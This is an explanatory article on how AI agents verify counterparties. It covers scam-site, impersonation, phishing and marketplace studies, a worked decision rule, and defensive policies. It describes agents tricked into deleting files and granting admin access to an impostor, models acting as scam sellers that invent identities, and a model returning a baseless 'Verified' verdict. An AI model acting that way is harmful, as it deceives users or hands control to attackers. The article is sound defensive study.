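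1Password repeated the test after giving the models 1,200 words of general security advice, such as checking a link's domain before opening it. Every model then scored about 95% or more, and critical failures fell from 287 to 10. 1Password wrote both the advice and the scenarios, so the advice may help less in other situations. The scores also don't measure how often the advice would make an agent refuse a legitimate request.

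*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test from November, measured both. It gave agents ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental, on rebuilt versions of 363 reported scam websites and 53 legitimate ones. GPT-5.6 Luna took the harmful final step in 11% of the scam tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 35%, with Claude Haiku 5.5, Qwen3.8 Flash, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in between. In scams that involved impersonating a brand or an authority, the rates ranged from 10% to 23%.

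When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same agents identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk before going ahead. The most common reason it gave for going ahead was the user's request, as if an instruction to book a rental also approved whatever terms the site imposed.

A direct question hints that something may be wrong, so the 97% doesn't prove that the agents had recognised the scams while working. But when Wu and colleagues added a one-sentence warning to the request in tests of three models, deception fell by 24 percentage points, while task completion on legitimate sites fell by only 3 points. The agents therefore seem to have been deceived more because they didn't stop to check than because they couldn't recognise a scam.

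The agents also made little use of outside evidence. Two models were allowed to consult other websites in a set of 100 runs and never did. Hiding the web address barely changed the results, which suggests that the agents judged sites mostly by what was on the page, which an impostor can copy. A careful copy of a genuine shop could be harder to spot than these sites were, because Wu and colleagues made sure that each site showed a warning sign before the final step, and had to add the sign themselves on about half of them. However, several of the models were small and cheap, and stronger models may do better.

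### Owners, sellers and fellow agents

Agents also have to judge whether people and other agents are who they say they are. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenClaw agents with their own email accounts and access to Discord, a chat service, while twenty researchers tried to mislead them for two weeks. One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent, which used Kimi K2.5, detected that the account's permanent ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate.

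The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. In that channel, the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the claim. It deleted its memory and configuration files on request and gave the impostor administrative access. Several other researchers had tried to pose as an owner and failed, so the case shows that the attack can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

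Two agents using Claude Opus 4.6 made a subtler mistake. A researcher emailed them from his own address, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him. But to confirm their decision, they messaged the owner's Discord account to ask whether the owner still controlled it. If the researcher's story had been true, the impostor would have received that message and could have answered yes.

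In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft tested buying agents in a simulated market and had some businesses add false awards or invented customer reviews to their descriptions. These additions made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid the dishonest businesses more often. Every model also chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. An impostor who answers quickly could therefore win a sale before the agent has read the genuine company's reply.

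Language models can also act as dishonest sellers. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested ten models that were told to offer a "free" item and collect a delivery fee in advance. In 61% of 1,200 conversations, the buyer paid before receiving anything. The buyers were models playing set characters, from trusting to guarded, so the figure doesn't show how often a real shopping agent would pay. Only one kind of buyer stopped the scam, and the most willing sellers got around that buyer by inventing an identity. Personal details given in conversation are therefore poor evidence of a counterparty's identity.

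### A decision rule with invented numbers

How sure an agent needs to be depends on what it could gain or lose. Let *p* be the probability that the counterparty is authentic, *G* the gain from dealing with an authentic one, and *L* the loss from dealing with an impostor. If walking away costs nothing, the agent should proceed when the expected result is positive:

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

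All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that sending the small firm's invoices through a new email tool saves the owner $5 worth of time, while an impostor with the firm's email key and customer list would cost $2,000. The threshold is 2,000 / 2,005, or 0.9975. An agent that is 98% sure should not proceed, because it would lose an average of $35.10 per attempt:

0.98 × $5 − 0.02 × $2,000 = −$35.10.

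A probability of 0.98 means odds of 49 to 1 that the tool is authentic. Evidence multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two shares in the table, just as a high download count does.

| Evidence | Genuine parties that show it | Impostors that show it | New *p* | Proceed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description that anyone can copy | 100% | 100% | 0.98 | No |
| Passes a good check | 99% | 0.1% | 0.99998 | Yes |
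| Passes a weak check | 99% | 50% | 0.990 | No |
| Fails the good check | 1% | 99.9% | 0.33 | No |

The copied description doesn't change *p*, however professional it sounds. Passing the good check multiplies the odds by 990. A much worse check would also be enough, even one that 12% of impostors passed, because the odds only have to rise from 49 to just over 400.

A party that fails the good check still has a one-in-three chance of being genuine, because genuine parties far outnumber impostors. The agent should stop, but it has no grounds to accuse anyone of fraud.

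An agent can multiply the odds that a source is genuine once for each of two checks only if impostors who pass the first are no more likely than other impostors to pass the second. A logo, a badge and a testimonial on the same page don't meet this condition, because whoever controls the page can add all three.

The rule also counts a certain loss of $5 as equal to a 1-in-400 chance of losing $2,000. A firm that couldn't survive the larger loss should set a higher threshold.

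### Why the real rates are hard to know

The impostors' pass rate matters most and is the hardest to measure, because impostors adapt. *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tested six models on phishing emails from old public collections, and the models handled all of them safely. The researchers then used a program to adapt new emails to the models' responses. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did fairly well, but Qwen3.7-Plus, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 missed many of the new emails. Four of nine other models detected less than 10% of such emails and complied with more than 45%.

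The batches were small, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But if the check relies on a model's judgement, the share of impostors that pass could rise from nearly none to more than 90% as attackers adapt. At 90%, passing would raise *p* only from 0.98 to about 0.982. A check of who controls a domain or a key should stay more reliable, because rewording a message doesn't help an impostor pass it.

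The starting probability that a counterparty is genuine is also uncertain. Estimates of the share of agent skills that are malicious differ about a hundredfold, and they count many malicious skills that impersonate nobody. The starting probability also depends on how the agent encountered the counterparty. It should be lower for a tool from an unsolicited email than for one linked from a known supplier's website, even if both have the same name.

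Genuine parties can fail checks too, for instance because they have never signed their releases or have recently changed domains. Since nobody has reliable values for all these rates, an agent's software shouldn't act on a precise calculated value of *p*. The rule is more useful for comparing policies, for example by showing that reducing *L* can work as well as raising *p*.

### Six policies

| Policy | What it changes | Main cost |
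|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Raises *p* for listed parties | Somebody has to maintain the list |
| Trust on first use | Raises *p* from the second contact on | The first contact remains unprotected |
| Check through a second channel | Raises *p* before the first payment | Takes time and needs a reliable starting point |
| Limits on what an unproven party receives | Lowers *L* | Some tasks take longer or become impossible |
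| Asking the user | Adds the user's knowledge | The user's attention |
| Abstaining | Avoids *L* | Gives up *G* |

An allowlist suits a company whose agents deal with the same few dozen suppliers. The list should record exact domains or keys instead of company names, since an impostor can copy a name.

Trust on first use works for domains and account IDs as well as for signing keys. The agent that Shapira and colleagues deceived had compared IDs correctly in one channel, but its knowledge didn't carry over to the next channel. They suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. More generally, the record of the first contact has to be available in every conversation, and no counterparty should be able to edit it.

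Checking the publisher against its earlier record would not have caught the backdoor in the fake Postmark server, because the same publisher added it. Good behaviour on small jobs therefore shouldn't automatically earn a counterparty access to larger ones.

An agent can check a request through a second channel by contacting the supposed sender by a route it knew before the request arrived, such as the domain on last year's contract or a phone number in the firm's accounts. A link or number in the suspicious message does not count, because whoever sent the message chose it. Asking an account whether it has been stolen also fails, because a thief would control the reply. The two agents that tried this had no independent way to reach their owner, and they rejected every other proof the researcher offered. An owner who really had lost both accounts could not have regained control. Owners should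 agree on a recovery method in advance, perhaps involving a second person.

Limiting access can make a check unnecessary by reducing the possible loss. At *p* = 0.98 and *G* = $5, the agent can proceed without a check if the possible loss is below $245. In the invoice example, it could give the tool a temporary key that allows it to send one harmless test message but not to read the mailbox or export contacts. For purchases, a spending cap also limits the loss. Limits are less helpful when a task can't be divided, as with a single large payment.

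Asking the owner makes sense if they know something the agent doesn't, such as which email company the firm already uses. If the owner always answered correctly, asking would be worth up to $4.90 in the example, since the answer would let the agent earn the $5 98% of the time. Asking makes no sense for very small payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied a payment system for agents in which the median payment was $0.007. At an assumed $1 per human review, checking a payment of that size would cost 143 times its value. They estimate that reviewing flagged payments becomes affordable for typical payments above roughly five cents.

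An agent that can't find enough evidence should abstain, as ProbeID does when no tool's answers match its records closely enough. Abstaining does little harm if the owner can send the invoices tomorrow, but a lot if a deadline passes tonight. It also lets an attacker who can make a check fail stop the agent from working. The agent should therefore save its work and tell the owner which check failed, so that a person can finish the job.

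### Should the model judge, or should software enforce the check?

The tests give several reasons not to let the model doing the task make the final decision about whom to trust. The model's advantage is that it can assess a party it has never seen, while ordinary software can only apply rules written beforehand.

First, a model may recognise a risk and take the harmful step anyway, or notice the risk only afterwards, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the stolen password. Software can check the domain every time before it releases a password, and withhold the password if the domain doesn't match.

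Models can also mistake a user's answers for proof of identity. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly said they could not verify a user's claim to be their developer. When the user asked them to test the claim, some invented a quiz, decided what a convincing answer would be, marked the user's replies and returned the verdict "Verified" with no evidence other than those replies.

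Even accurate information about identity can mislead a model. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) reports tests in which the model MiniMax-M3 worked with other agents in three agent programs. Hiding the other agents' identities improved 20 of 24 measures. Proving that the displayed identities were genuine increased the final harm in all three programs, apparently because the model then relied on them more. Forcing a check before the agent changed any files improved six of eight measures in two programs but worsened six of eight in the third. The tests covered only one model, and forcing a check isn't enough if the check is badly designed. Still, the result suggests that software should use a verified identity to decide what a party may do, without presenting it to the model as a reason for confidence.

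There is also a case for checking a counterparty's identity before the model reads any of its text. A persuasive description or hidden instruction can affect everything the model does after reading it, including how it reports the result of a check. If software rejects the domain first, the model never reads the text. This doesn't protect the model from malicious instructions on a genuine party's page.

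*PCM* (2026) applies a similar principle to messages between agents. Suppose one agent asks another to refund $120 and states that the customer qualifies. The first agent's signature would not make the statement true. *PCM* therefore gives the signing key to a separate service that the agents can't control and sends their tool calls through it. The receiving agent can then ask for evidence that an event took place instead of relying on the other agent's word. The service can confirm what passed through it, but not whether the original order was honest.

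Software can check an identity only if it is given the domain or key to expect. That should come from the user, a contract or a reviewed list, because a model supplying it from memory may invent it, as models did with the owners of recent GitHub projects. Software is also poor at detecting deals that make no sense. Many of the scams that Wu and colleagues rebuilt were investment schemes or demands for advance fees, and a domain check would pass a fraudster who used their own domain and name. A model can recognise that a 200-rouble fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus is absurd.

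It seems best to let software set the limits and let the model only tighten them. The model could then stop a payment the software would allow, but not approve one the software has blocked. A separate model with no task to complete could do the judging, since the agents in *ScamWorld* were much better at spotting scams when that was all they had to do. This would cause some unnecessary stops, as models in that test wrongly called up to 9% of legitimate sites scams when asked directly. Adaptive attackers would presumably learn to mislead the second model too.

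### What strict checking costs, and what it misses

Every extra check can produce another question for the user. In Srivastava and Paul's system, seven detectors that each flagged 10% of honest activity would together have sent 47% of it to a reviewer. Few users would keep reading that many warnings. Setting one false-alarm limit for all the detectors together reduces the number of warnings, and so does asking once per supplier instead of once per message. Each question should show the exact domain, the domain on file and what the tool will be able to access, so that the user can notice a difference.

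Allowlists and records of past behaviour can unfairly exclude honest new businesses. If every agent blocked parties without a history, no newcomer could ever build one. *SoK* (2026) warns that one attacker can create many identities to manipulate a reputation system, so relying on other agents' recommendations isn't a safe alternative. Small trial jobs are fairer, although they still favour established companies. A newcomer can start with work where the possible loss is low and add evidence over time, such as a confirmed company registration.

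The most serious limitation is that an authentic party can still do harm. Srivastava and Paul's benchmark has 20 kinds of payment fraud or misuse, and in six of them the seller is who it claims to be. In one of the six, the seller charges 15% to 70% more than it quoted. The researchers' detectors caught only 3% of these cases, because honest prices in the simulated data often moved by similar amounts. Both researchers work for Gordon AI, which released the detectors, so they had no obvious interest in reporting such a poor result.

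The decision rule can include this risk. Suppose one genuine email provider in 200 would mishandle the customer list and cause the same $2,000 loss. Even with perfect proof of identity, the expected result is then negative:

0.995 × $5 − 0.005 × $2,000 = −$5.03.

No identity check can fix this. The owner would need a provider with a better record, or a way to limit the loss, such as giving the provider only this month's customer addresses.

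### Deciding about the invoices

The small firm's agent can now handle the original request to email this month's invoices as follows. It has no email tool yet, and the invented figures above still apply.

1. Find out who is meant. The agent's software looks in the firm's accounts and finds that the firm already pays Fernpost, whose bills give the domain fernpost.example. If there were no such record, the agent would ask the owner which email company they use before searching for one.

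2. Filter the candidates. A registry search returns two tools called "Fernpost Mail", one under fernpost.example and one under fernpost-mail.example. The software drops the second because its domain is not the one on file. The model has read neither description.

3. Check through a second channel. The remaining name matches, but the agent's software doesn't yet know that Fernpost still offers this tool. It opens fernpost.example directly, follows the company's link to the exact server name, and confirms that the registry entry and its address match. If this check is as good as the one in the example, *p* rises from 0.98 to about 0.99998, well above the threshold of 0.9975. If it fails, the agent leaves the invoices as drafts and tells the owner why.

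4. Limit the possible loss. The software requests a key that lasts one day and can only send mail to customers on this month's list. It cannot read the mailbox or export contacts. The software also fixes the bank details on the invoices, so that neither the tool nor the model can change them.

5. Ask once. The owner sees the domain, the matching domain from the bill, the number of customers and the price, and approves the connection.

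6. Try one message. The agent sends a sample invoice to the owner's own address. A good result shows that the tool works, though not that it keeps no secret copy, which is why the limits in step 4 remain in place.

7. Send the rest, and stop if the terms change. If the tool suddenly asks for an "activation fee" or access to all contacts, the model can halt the job. It cannot agree to the new terms, because the owner never approved them.

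8. Keep a record. The software stores the domain, the server name and the approved version. Next month it can skip the search and the approval if nothing has changed. If the address or the requested permissions differ, it returns to step 3.
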